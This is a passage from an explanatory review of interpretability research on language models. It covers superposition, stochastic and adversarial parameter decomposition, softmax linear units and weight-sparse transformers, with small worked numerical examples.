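testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the Goodfire studies but pointed out that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether the methods work on their unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that worry safety researchers most.

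### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model if it has little spare capacity.

One reason is that the stream has to compress much more than the neurons do. GPT-3's millions of neurons all write to a stream of 12,288 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Each layer has about 49,000 neurons, which gives more room. Linsefors also argues, partly from work on toy models, that superposition in both the stream and the neurons would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the gain.

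A language model doesn't need a separate feature for each person it has information about. With 1,000 neurons for general properties such as nationality or profession, there are about 166 million ways to choose three. If each neuron has one meaning, such combinations can represent many people without superposition. This weakens the argument by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues that language models must have more features than neurons because they have information about so many people. It also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over neurons with related meanings, though they did not test whether such combinations account for all of a model's knowledge.

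### New models, new tools and a new standard

Researchers in 2023 found that few neurons in language models were readable, while researchers in 2026 found that most were. Differences between the models they studied may explain part of this. Cammarata's experiments clearly isolate this cause for InceptionV1, since the original architecture still produced messy layers when Cammarata retrained it. The evidence is weaker for language models. Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, and both models differ from Qwen3-32B in size, training data and neuron design.

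The tools have also improved. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions after reading a few excerpts, while the agents in 2026 could run experiments and check their guesses. The J-lens and attribution methods also showed how a neuron affects the output. They would have helped with the "John" neuron, which looks polysemantic to anyone who reads only the texts that activate it.

The meaning of "interpretable" has also changed. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers have used to decide whether a unit has one meaning: it is active on a coherent set of inputs, detects one concept reliably, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, does badly on the coherence of its inputs but well on having a single causal role.

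Bricken and colleagues rated neurons on texts from their whole range of activations, but the 2026 studies give most weight to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues have a good reason for this, since weak activations had little effect on the model's predictions. But the harder test in 2023 can't fully explain the neurons' low scores, because SAE latents scored well on it. Running the new tools on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

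### Splitting the weights into parts

Neurons and latents both describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits a network's weights into parts that each do a small piece of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

The basic part is a rank-one matrix, which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. Suppose a layer has the weight matrix

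W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 1), the first part gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so the layer needs only the first. For (1, −1), it needs only the second, which gives (2, −2). Splitting W into its two columns would also add up to the right matrix, but the layer would need both columns for both inputs. Parameter decomposition searches for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible.

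The difficulty is deciding which parts an input needs. If two parts contribute 5 and −5, removing both changes nothing, although each has a large effect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with this by removing the supposedly unnecessary parts by random amounts. For each part, a small network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the part by

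m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from absent to whole. Training keeps the network's output close to the original for these random choices while pushing the importances down. Two parts that cancel would fail this test, because they would rarely shrink by the same amount.

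The version for language models is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random choices can miss a rare combination that changes the output, so VPD searches for such combinations deliberately. Goodfire describes the result as a set of simple parts, only a small fraction of which are needed to explain the model's behaviour on any given input.

The parts add up to the model's own weights, an advantage over a transcoder, whose weights need not resemble those of the layer it replaces. But researchers still have to train the decomposition and then work out which parts belong together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping the parts into larger mechanisms. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on the gradients of the output would work best, but grouping parts that are important on the same inputs recovered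 the known mechanisms better.

Linsefors, who worked on VPD, also uses it as evidence about superposition. The method found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If the neurons were computing many more functions than there are neurons, we would expect VPD to find more parts than neurons. The argument assumes that VPD found all the parts, which is hard to check in a model whose mechanisms nobody knows.

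### Training models to be readable

Researchers can also change how they train a model so that it needs less untangling afterwards. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) by replacing the nonlinearity in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x lists the weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer. The softmax makes the neurons compete. If four neurons each have a weighted sum of 1, each ends up with an activation of 0.25. If one has a sum of 4 and the others have 0, it keeps an activation of about 3.8. Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore weakens it, so training has a reason to give it its own neuron.

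The share of neurons that seemed to match a recognisable concept rose from 35% to 60%, according to raters who did not know which model each neuron came from. SoLU alone made the model worse at predicting text. A normalisation step after SoLU restored performance but can also amplify small activations again, so features in superposition could still get through. The researchers warned that SoLU might make some features easier to read by hiding others more deeply.

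Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a given task, replacing everything else with its average activation. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task relied mainly on two neurons in the first layer. One was active on any quotation mark, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal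 to the end of the text. Across their tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimated that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

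A company is unlikely to spend that much on its main product, so the team also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with linear maps that translate activations between them at each layer. Some changes to a feature in the sparse model had the expected effect in the ordinary one. But a sparse model used this way is a trained proxy, so researchers have to check its faithfulness, as they do with a transcoder.
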